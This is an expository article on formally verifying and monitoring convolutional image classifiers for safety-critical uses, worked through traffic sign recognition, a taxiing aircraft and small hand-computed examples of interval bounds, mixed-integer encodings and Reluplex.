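# Formal verification and layer monitoring of convolutional image classifiers in safety-critical use

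## What a convolutional classifier computes and how it fails

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by repeating a few simple arithmetic operations to compute a score for each possible class, then choosing the class with the highest score. The numbers that govern this arithmetic come from training on labelled examples, not from rules written by a programmer. The program can therefore run exactly as coded and still mislabel an image, which matters in a car, an aircraft or a clinic. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network gives the required output for every input in a stated set. Layer monitoring compares the network's internal values during use with values recorded beforehand, and raises an alarm when they look unusual.

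A driver-assistance system can show the current speed limit by reading road signs. A camera films the road, a detector crops the image to the sign, and a classifier identifies the sign. EU law requires intelligent speed assistance in all new passenger and goods vehicles from 7 July 2024 (European Commission, 2021), and reading signs by camera is one way to determine the limit.

The usual test for such a classifier is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues compiled from about ten hours of video filmed from a car (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It has 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes, and 12,630 of those images form the test set. Each physical sign contributes 30 images, taken as the car approached, and all 30 are in either the training set or the test set. The 12,630 test images therefore show only 421 different signs.

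### From pixels to scores

A colour image of 48 × 48 pixels is three square arrays of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, or 6,912 numbers in all. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across these arrays. At every position it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The function ReLU, max(0, z), then replaces a negative result by zero. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, give the general formula, which with ReLU and a single input array reads

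$$a_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{m,n} W_{m,n}\, x_{i+m,\,j+n}\Big)$$

where x is the input array, W the filter, b the constant and a the activation, the number that the unit at position (i, j) outputs. With several input arrays the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose each row of a 3 × 3 filter is −1, 0, 1. On a uniform grey patch, the products cancel and the activation is 0. On a patch whose rows are each 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, each row adds 0.7 and the activation is 2.1. If the patch is flipped left to right, the sum is −2.1, and ReLU sets it to 0. The filter therefore responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, anywhere in the image.

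Many networks apply max pooling between convolutions, keeping only the largest activation in each 2×2 block. This halves the width and height and makes the result less sensitive to a one-pixel shift of a sign. The last layers are fully connected, so each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. In this account, the final layer is purely linear and its outputs are the class scores.

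Stallkamp and colleagues give the layout of one network from the team that won the 2011 GTSRB competition. The values in the last column of the table below follow from the filter sizes.

| Layer | Output | Part of the image that affects one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 arrays of 48 × 48 | 1 × 1 pixel |
| Convolution, 7 × 7 | 100 arrays of 42 × 42 | 7 × 7 |
| Max pooling | 100 arrays of 21 × 21 | 8 × 8 |
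| Convolution, 4 × 4 | 150 arrays of 18 × 18 | 14 × 14 |
| Max pooling | 150 arrays of 9 × 9 | 16 × 16 |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 | 250 arrays of 6 × 6 | 28 × 28 |
| Max pooling | 250 arrays of 3 × 3 | 32 × 32 |
| Fully connected | 300 numbers | whole image |
| Fully connected | 43 scores | whole image |

If every filter takes input from every array in the previous layer, this network has about 1.5 million weights. Training adjusts them step by step so that the correct class scores higher on the training images.

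The table may also explain why early and late layers differ. A unit in the first convolution depends on 49 pixels, enough to detect an edge, a corner or a patch of red. A unit in the third depends on more than half the width of the image and combines thousands of earlier activations, so it can respond to a digit or the rim of a triangle. This is only a tendency, since training does not assign meanings to units and many late units respond to mixtures of features that have no common name.

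### The margin and the softmax score

Suppose the camera films a 30 km/h sign and the network gives "30" a score of 8.1, "80" a score of 7.4 and every other class a lower score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.7. It is positive, so the classification is correct. If the scores for "30" and "80" were swapped, the margin would be −0.7 and the system would show 80. Even when a classifier is wrong, it often ranks the correct class near the top. Cireșan, Meier and Schmidhuber, members of the winning team, report in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) that their committee of networks made 68 errors on the test set, with the correct class in second place in over 80% of them.

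Nobody can compute the margin on the road, since it requires the correct answer. What is available there is the softmax score, which many systems display as a "confidence":

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here s is the list of class scores. The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. Suppose the top score is 5 higher than the other 42 scores, which are all equal. Softmax then gives the top class 0.78. Doubling every weight and constant in the final layer doubles all the scores, so the lead becomes 10 and the top class's softmax output rises to 0.998, but the predicted label for every image stays the same.

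There is also no option for "none of these", because the 43 softmax scores must sum to 1 even when the picture shows a dog. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, the top softmax score was between 0.95 and 1. A developer can still measure how often answers with a score above 0.99 are correct, but that figure is useful only for images like the ones measured.

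### Four kinds of failure

Some errors occur on ordinary images. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the winning committee's errors to a single physical sign, a yellow diamond marking right of way. The committee misclassified half of the images of this sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly gone. Most methods in the competition made errors mainly on speed limits and triangular danger signs, where they got the outline right but the number or symbol wrong. People make this mistake too, and more often than the committee did. They averaged 97.63% accuracy on speed limits, against the committee's 99.47%. But people can usually identify the overexposed diamond by its shape alone.

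An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not represent. Stallkamp and colleagues labelled signs of 70 classes in their video for GTSRB but kept only 43, mainly because the rest were too rare. A car on the same roads would therefore pass 27 classes of sign that a classifier trained on GTSRB cannot label correctly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call this novelty and distinguish it from a shift in conditions, where fog, snow, darkness or a faulty sensor has altered the image of a known sign. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that standard classifiers for the ten largest GTSRB classes reached only around 50% accuracy under a change of brightness. Ordinary variation in daylight was apparently enough to cause this, since Stallkamp and colleagues filmed only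 in daytime, although the 2025 work describes the dark images as taken at night.

Ferreira and colleagues insist that an out-of-distribution input is not necessarily misclassified. The classifier may well label a snow-covered stop sign correctly, and it may mislabel a clean one in sunshine.

Small changes to an image can also flip the label. Changing each input by 2/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to see. If the margin near a given image behaves like a weighted sum of the 6,912 inputs, with weights of size 0.05, then moving every input by that amount in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 6,912 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about 2.7. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.03. A network can therefore withstand camera noise but fail against someone who computes the harmful direction, and random testing is a poor way to find the problem.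 Verification usually aims to prove local robustness, which means that no change within a stated distance alters the label.

Finally, even if the network itself is correct, the car's computer may compute something different. A programmer may have swapped the red and blue arrays, or cropped the sign differently than in training. A memory fault may flip one bit of a stored weight. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.05 to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Cheng and colleagues note that hardware faults can affect predictions and leave them to conventional safety engineering under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Pictures from a defective camera are a borderline case, but they belong with the out-of-distribution inputs because the classifier that receives them is intact.

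The four kinds of failure overlap, and a single bad reading can have more than one cause. Distinguishing them is still useful because evidence that rules out one often does not help rule out another.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of a given set of images that the classifier labels correctly. On the public leaderboard for the GTSRB benchmark (Institut für Neuroinformatik, *Results*), the best convolutional network scores 99.71% and the average human 98.84%. Accuracy depends on the image set as well as the network. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, trained a modern convolutional network on GTSRB that scored 99.9% on the GTSRB test images, but 87–89% on computer-generated pictures of the same 43 German signs and 77.1% on a cruder synthetic set. High accuracy on one image set therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy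 on images from another source. Part of the drop may come from the artificial look of the synthetic pictures, so these lower scores don't estimate performance on real roads.

Accuracy is lower on a wider set of real signs. Zhao and colleagues collected over a million images in 454 categories from many countries, and ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, scored 92.6% on their test set. It scored 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, the size at which distant signs appear. ResNet50 generalized well to signs from a country missing from its training data, scoring 94.9% on GTSRB after training without any German images.

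Sielemann and colleagues define robustness as the stability of a model's performance when its input is perturbed. In their test, a smaller network's robustness score fell from 0.90 without motion blur to 0.84 with heavy blur. A classifier can be robust without being accurate. For example, one that labels every image "stop" is perfectly robust to any perturbation of the pixels but almost always wrong.

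A safety engineer wants to know a classifier's reliability, which is its failure rate under the operating conditions. These are the range of scenes, weather, sensors and uses for which the system is approved. The failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. For example, with invented numbers, if the classifier errs on 0.3% of signs in good light and 10% at dusk, and one sign in twenty comes at dusk, the overall rate is about 0.8% and dusk accounts for nearly two thirds of the failures. A test set filmed by day would miss all the dusk failures. Errors also differ in severity. Showing 80 in a 30 zone is far worse than showing 30 in an 80 zone, but GTSRB counts every error equally.

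How often a system fails also depends on the parts around the classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks, which use stickers to make a sign undetectable, on four production car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, although one attack worked every time against certain functions. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment of detection, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, hiding succeeds in 3% of cases and faking in 97%. The same memory could also preserve a misread sign. Real errors are hardly independent, as the overexposed diamond shows,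 so nobody can derive the system's failure rate from the classifier's accuracy alone.

### What each kind of evidence claims to add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the sign classifier, it would include the operating conditions, the ways the system can fail under them, and reasons to believe that each failure is rare enough or harmless enough.

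Testing estimates how often the classifier errs on images like those in the test set, so it mainly addresses errors on ordinary images. Verification is meant to show that no input in a precisely described set gets a wrong label, which in practice mostly means ruling out small changes that flip the label. Monitoring is meant to raise an alarm during use, when the correct answer is unknown. It is mainly for out-of-distribution inputs, though a good monitor should also catch some ordinary errors. Explanation is meant to identify the pixels behind a classification. This can reveal, before anyone relies on the system, that a classifier makes ordinary errors or fails in new surroundings because it depends on the background instead of the sign. All four methods miss hardware and implementation faults unless the engineers test, verify or monitor the program that runs in the car.

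## Choosing the property to prove

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. Its user must first write a specification, a precise statement of which inputs the property covers and what the network must output for them. The obvious property for a sign classifier, that it recognises every stop sign, is hard to specify. The output condition is simply that the score for "stop" exceeds the other 42 scores, but the input condition must define which arrays of 6,912 numbers are pictures of a stop sign, and nobody has a formula for that.

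Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that such a formula probably cannot be written, because it would have to capture, in terms of pixels, every position, shape, angle and colour that a stop sign can have in a picture. Anyone who had it could use it to detect stop signs without training a network.

Engineers therefore prove something about a smaller or different set of images. The choice of set largely decides what the proof is worth.

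### A box around one photograph

The most common substitute is local robustness. Take an image x whose correct class is y, and write s for the class scores. The property is

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\qquad s_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} s_k(x') > 0$$

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any of the 6,912 numbers, and ε is the perturbation radius. The left side of the inequality is the margin. The images covered form a box centred on x, in which each number can independently move up or down by up to ε.

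Cameras usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the network receives it divided by 255. With ε = 1/255, a stored value of 100 can become 99 or 101. With ε = 8/255, it can become anything from 92 to 108, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. Even the smaller radius allows about 10³²⁹⁸ different whole-number images. That is too many to test one by one, but a verifier can compute a lower bound on the margin that holds for the whole box.

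In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the problems on which research groups compare their verifiers each year. One set uses three classifiers trained on GTSRB, with three test images for each and radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in steps of the 0-to-255 scale, which gives 45 specifications about at most nine photographs.

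The box leaves out many harmless changes. If a sign's edge separates pixels of 0.2 from pixels of 0.9, sliding the picture sideways by one pixel changes some values by 0.7, or about 178 steps. A radius large enough to include this shift would also include pictures of other signs.

On a faint image, even a perturbation bound of 8/255 can be too large. Suppose fog has left the digits of a 30 sign at pixel value 40 and their background at 52. Changing each pixel by at most eight steps is enough to redraw the sign as a faint 80, with digits at 44 on a background of 48. The specification still requires the answer "30". A failed proof on such an image may therefore reflect an unreasonable specification rather than a bad network.

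### Brightness, blur and rotation

Ordinary disturbances change pixels together. If the light fades, every pixel value drops at once. The simplest model of this is x′ = x + b, with one number b for the whole image. Suppose b can go down to −0.2, or 51 of the 255 intensity steps. A box around x would need ε = 51/255 to include the darkest version, and it would then also contain a vast number of images unrelated to fading light. A specification that varies only b contains only the darkened versions of x.

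The engineer can add this formula as an extra layer before the classifier, so that b becomes the only input of the combined network. ReLU replaces any values below zero with zero, so they cause no problem. Blur works similarly. If B(x) is a fully blurred copy of the image x, then (1 − t)x + tB(x) runs from the sharp image to the blurred one as t goes from 0 to 1.

Rotation is harder to verify because the pixel values are not a simple linear function of the angle. Each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point between pixels of the original, and that point moves as the angle changes. The verifier therefore has to work with bounds on the values.

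The usefulness of these formulas depends on how accurately they model the disturbance. Real dusk also brings sensor noise, headlights and a change of colour, and a proof for x + b covers none of them.

### Moving the camera

The effect of a small camera movement on an image depends on how far away each object is. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, accounts for this with a dense three-dimensional map of an indoor scene. It projects the map into images for a range of camera positions and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These values define a box whose width varies by pixel, and the classifier must give every image in the box the same label. The benchmark's classifiers sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes.

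A proof for the box covers the camera movement as long as the recorded bounds are right. It also covers many images that no camera position would produce, since the box lets neighbouring pixels vary independently. This makes the property harder to prove than it needs to be.

The ranges that Ladner and colleagues give are tiny. The camera moves by about 0.00001 m along one axis or turns by about 0.00025 degrees around another. The movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, roughly how much a 10 cm aluminium bracket lengthens when it warms by four or five degrees. If the picture is 60 degrees wide, each pixel spans about one degree, so the turn shifts the image by about 1/4,000 of a pixel.

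Robots have to cope with much larger camera errors. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for networks that control robot arms, tests wrist cameras whose mounts are off by 1 to 15 degrees and 2 to 30 mm. Even the smallest rotation is 4,000 times the MetaRoom range, and the smallest shift is 200 times the range. In hardware trials of a gear-assembly task, *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports that moving the camera 2 cm sideways cut one control network's success from 90% to 10% of 20 attempts, while another network still succeeded in 90%. These results show what size of camera error matters in practice, but not how the MetaRoom classifiers would behave, because the robot networks choose movements instead of labels.

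An engineer could cover a realistic range of one movement with many small proofs, but combining movements requires too many. An interval of ±2 mm contains 200 intervals of ±0.01 mm, which is manageable. Allowing a turn of ±1 degree at the same time multiplies that by 4,000, to 800,000 proofs for a single view of a single object, without covering the other four directions of movement. The MetaRoom ranges therefore provide almost no assurance for a robot. The benchmark is valuable because its proofs are stated in terms of a physical quantity.

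Larger ranges are possible if the guarantee does not have to be certain. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) evaluates a robot's network on randomly drawn camera offsets of up to 1 mm and 1 degree in all six directions, and offers a probabilistic guarantee.

### Letting a generator draw the images

Nobody has a usable formula for fog or snow on a sign, but a network can learn to draw them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, put such a network inside the specification. Their generator G takes an image x and a short list z of latent variables, numbers that control how the picture changes. The specification covers the images

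$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta \,\}$$

where μ and σ are networks that give the typical latent values for x and their spread. Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier and ask the verifier whether the label stays correct for every z up to size δ.

They tried this on small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each kind of change, they took the first 100 correctly classified test images and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number certified (proved) for some of the changes.

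| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | MNIST | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Blur | MNIST | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Rotation | MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Blur | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The classifier may still be right about an uncertified image, because the verifier may have run out of time. The rows also don't allow a fair comparison between kinds of change, because the latent distance δ has no physical unit and σ rescales it for every image. For example, δ = 0.1 may stand for a slight change of brightness and a large rotation. An operator therefore can't use this table to find out how many degrees of tilt the classifier tolerates.

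Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the generator captures the real change. They cite a theorem that if the generator was trained well enough, a real altered image is probably close to some generated image. But a proof about the generated image doesn't automatically extend to the real one. They also propose that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples, the images on which a proof fails. A counterexample may be due to a poor classifier or a badly generated image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the call for human checks.

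Counterexamples can reveal problems with the generator only when a proof fails. If the generator never learned to draw dense fog, the property is easier to prove because the proof doesn't cover images of dense fog, and a successful proof produces no counterexample that would expose the gap. Someone therefore has to check the generator separately.

### The taxiing aircraft

A generator can also build an image from a description of the scene, without a starting photograph. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to steer along a runway. The description consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

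The generator takes the two scene variables and two latent variables, which represent details such as the visible part of a centreline dash. The generator and the steering network are joined into a single network with four inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They used a verifier to bound the steering angle over every image the generator can produce for each cell, then used those bounds to guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states.

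Several simplifications made this tractable. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images were in colour and measured 200 × 360 pixels, while the steering network used 8 × 16 grey images. The first generator was a convolutional network too complex for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one to imitate it.

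The guarantee holds only for images that this smaller generator can produce. To measure how well those images cover the training data, Katz and colleagues found the closest image the generator could produce to each of the 10,000 training images. They then plotted the share of training images that had a match within a given distance, a measure they call recall. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. Using recall, they found that another generator had mostly learned to draw the gaps between the centreline dashes. They also checked that the steering network made similar errors on true and generated images.

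Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't establish how close a generated image must be to a real one. A distance of 1, spread evenly over 128 pixels, changes each pixel by about 23/255, nearly three times a radius of 8/255. The steering network could respond quite differently to two images that far apart. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the edges. This barely reduced recall, but the proof covers only 64% of the original latent square.

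A more basic limit is that the "true" images came from a flight simulator and show one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Recall measures how well the generator covers the simulator's images. Katz and colleagues did not measure how closely those images match the view from a real wing camera, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work.

The taxiing network is still a standard test case in the 2026 competition. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares image sources on the same task by the position the perception network estimates from their frames. It plots the median and middle half of those estimates against the true position. The estimated position is closer to what a controller needs than pixel distance is, but the middle half leaves out rare bad frames, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

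### A second network as the judge

Xie and colleagues specify a property closer to the one originally wanted. They train a separate detector for one class and use it to define the input set. For a self-driving car, the specification requires the driving network to slow down whenever the detector reports a stop sign. This covers every possible image, not only those close to a given photograph.

Xie and colleagues tested classifiers with three hidden layers of 12 units on ten GTSRB traffic sign classes, with the images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. The verifier proved that every classifier gives the class the detector reports. The same property failed on handwritten digits in every case where the verifier finished. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proofs succeeded on the sign images because of their low resolution.

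Xie and colleagues proved that two networks agree. The proof still holds if both make the same mistake, and a detector that never reports a sign satisfies the specification trivially. They therefore advise training the detector on different data and preferably giving it a different design. That should reduce shared errors, but the detector's accuracy still needs separate evidence.

### From certified images to future ones

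Specifications that start from a photograph yield one proof per photograph, and developers summarise them as a share. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at a stated radius. Suppose 80 of 100 randomly drawn images pass. The 95% interval for the share in the whole population, by a formula known as the Wilson interval, is

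$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{q^2}{2n} \pm q\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{q^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{q^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = 0.8,\ n = 100,\ q = 1.96$$

which gives about 71% to 87%. With 800 of 1,000 it narrows to about 77% to 82%. Even 100 out of 100 leaves an interval that reaches down to 96%.

The interval applies only to images drawn in the same way as the sample. GTSRB has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so 100 consecutive images may show only four signs, and the interval is then far too narrow. Wu and colleagues drew only from correctly classified images. If 80% of those pass and the classifier is 95% accurate, its certified accuracy is 76%. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, so the share that a tool solves there doesn't estimate certified accuracy.

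Each proof applies only to images inside its certified box. A new photograph taken on the road will almost never fall inside one, because it would have to match an old image to within eight steps in all 6,912 numbers. For new photographs, the results therefore support only a statistical expectation that about four in five similar images would also pass if someone ran the verifier on them.

A verifier can also certify a box around an image that the network misclassifies. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines local robustness with the true label, as above, so a misclassified image fails immediately. But it also describes the maximal safe radius, the largest ε within which the network keeps its own label, right or wrong. Only this second version is available during use, when the true label is unknown. A classifier that mistakes an overexposed yellow diamond for another sign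 may give the same wrong answer over a wide radius. A monitor that treated a large safe radius as evidence of correctness, rather than of stability, would let such errors through.

### A floor, or the wrong question?

Kwiatkowska and Zhang consider provable guarantees essential wherever a wrong decision can cause serious harm. In one of their examples, turning a single pixel of a dashboard-camera image green changed the classification of a traffic light from red to green. On this view, local robustness is a minimum requirement, and a classifier is not fit for a car, whatever its accuracy, if changes that no person would notice can flip the label.

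Other researchers doubt that the property covers what an operator needs to know. Wu and colleagues accept boxes as a specification against malicious attack but consider changes such as weather more relevant in many applications. Katz and colleagues object that pixel noise does not represent changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway. An operator may want to know how often the system will misread signs in rain next winter, and a proof for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not provide that rate.

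How to resolve the disagreement depends on whether anything in the operating conditions produces the changes inside the box. An attacker who can alter the image data can produce them, and so can a rounding or compression step with a known maximum error. In those cases the proof rules out a real failure. Random sensor noise rarely produces the particular changes that cause a misclassification, so a classifier can fail the proof and still be reliable on the road. Local robustness is therefore not strictly necessary for safety, although a counterexample at 1/255 is a good reason to distrust what the network has learned.

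The property should therefore be based on a particular hazard. For a tilted camera, the engineer would measure how far the mounts actually shift and prove the property over that range, or report how much of the range the proof covers. For dusk or fog, the specification needs an image generator and separate evidence that its images resemble those from the cars. Some researchers define the input set by the activations of a hidden layer and pair the proof with a monitor. For a sign under snow or a class missing from the training data, there is usually no specification to prove.

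## Computing a proof for a convolutional network

To prove local robustness, a verifier has to find the smallest margin in the box around a photograph, or at least a positive lower bound on it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true one given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

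The main methods can all be followed by hand on a very small network. Its image is a row of three grey pixels, x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.4), and the perturbation radius is ε = 0.1. One filter, (1, −1), slides along the row and gives

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - x_3, \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - 0.15$$

where m is the margin. For the original image, z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.1, so the margin is 0.25 and the classification is right. The smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.05. The property is therefore true, but not every method can prove it.

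### A convolution is a sparse matrix

The filter's two outputs are the product of a matrix and the image:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contains the filter's weights, shifted one place from the row above, and zeros elsewhere. Larger convolutions have the same form. In the competition-winning sign classifier described earlier, each unit of the first convolution uses 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 of the 6,912 inputs, so about 98% of each row is zero. The full matrix would have 1.2 billion entries but only 14,700 different weights, so a verifier usually runs the convolution directly instead of writing out the matrix.

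Many other layers are linear too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) lists average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations by constants once training is over. The verifier can leave out softmax, because it does not change which class has the highest score.

A chain of linear layers is itself a single linear function of the pixels, w·x + b, and its minimum over a box has a simple formula:

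$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(w \cdot x' + b\big) = w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If both ReLUs in the small network passed their inputs through unchanged, the margin would be x₁ − x₃ − 0.15. Its value at the centre of the box is 0.25 and the absolute values of its weights sum to 2, so verification would only require calculating the minimum, 0.25 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05.

ReLU and max pooling make the problem hard. Max pooling reduces to ReLU, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and a 2 × 2 block needs three such steps. ReLU is linear on either side of zero. A unit whose input stays positive throughout the box is stably active and passes the input through, while one whose input stays negative is stably inactive and outputs zero. Only unstable units, whose inputs can have either sign within the box, prevent the verifier from treating the network as linear.

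Because convolutions are linear, a verifier can carry the pixel box through them. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compute the convolution and pooling outputs for one image of a handwritten 6, place the box around those outputs, and verify only the fully connected part. They found no misclassification within 0.2 of those outputs, but at 0.3 the network could label the digit a 5. These distances measure changes in the outputs, not in the pixels. In the three-pixel network, moving each pixel by 0.1 can change z₁ by 0.2, so a box of 0.1 around z excludes the outputs of some images within 0.1 of x.

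### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every number through the network. The three pixels lie in [0.7, 0.9], [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. Therefore z₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5] and is stably active, while z₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and is unstable. The two ReLU outputs are at least 0.1 and 0, which gives

$$m \ge 0.1 + 0 - 0.15 = -0.05$$

This bound isn't positive, so it proves nothing. It is too low because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that z₁ and z₂ share the pixel x₂, and so combines values that cannot occur together. For z₁ to be 0.1, x₂ must be 0.6, but then z₂ is at least 0.1 because x₃ cannot exceed 0.5.

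Interval bounds get looser deeper in the network. Tjeng and colleagues note that the intervals are exact for the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs, because the pixels vary independently, but that loose bounds on one unit loosen the bounds on every later unit that depends on it.

### Encoding the network exactly

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y must satisfy

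$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

The second and fourth constraints force y = z when a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when a = 0, so together they describe ReLU exactly. The small network needs only one 0-or-1 variable, for z₂, because z₁ is stably active. The solver minimises x₁ − x₂ + y − 0.15 and finds a minimum of 0.05, which proves the property. For max pooling, the encoding uses one 0-or-1 variable per input to select the largest, and it drops any input whose upper bound is below another's lower bound.

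Tight values of l and u make the search much shorter. A solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For z₂ = 0, the correct output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow y to be as large as 0.075 when l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, and as large as 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1. On a small convolutional digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image and a search tree averaging two nodes. When they computed l and u for all possible images instead of only those in the box, the time rose to 58 seconds and the tree to 650 nodes.

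*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead searches for a counterexample, here an image in the box with m ≤ 0, by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU equation. The search might reach x = (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) with z₂ = 0.1 and an output of 0 for that unit. This satisfies the linear constraints and gives m = −0.05, but ReLU(0.1) is 0.1. Correcting the output raises m to 0.05, which violates m ≤ 0. The algorithm continues making such repairs, and if it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

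Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple problems. Reluplex solved all eight, while Gurobi solved only three within four hours. However, the encoding they gave Gurobi used one very large constant in place of the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues later found that their own mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that flips a label. The quality of the bounds apparently mattered more than the kind of solver.

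### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Both exact methods may have to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states for n unstable units. Complexity theory suggests that no method can always avoid such growth. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. If one of them could be solved in polynomial time, all of them could, but nobody has found a method that does this.

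In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues claimed that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the counterexample and checking it, but they had not shown that its numbers are short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

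For the other half, they translate 3SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for the one combination that violates this clause (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for the other seven. The network must also rule out values such as 0.4, but the part of the original construction meant to do this accepted everything between 0 and 1. The repaired version uses ½ − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(a − ½), which is zero only if a is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

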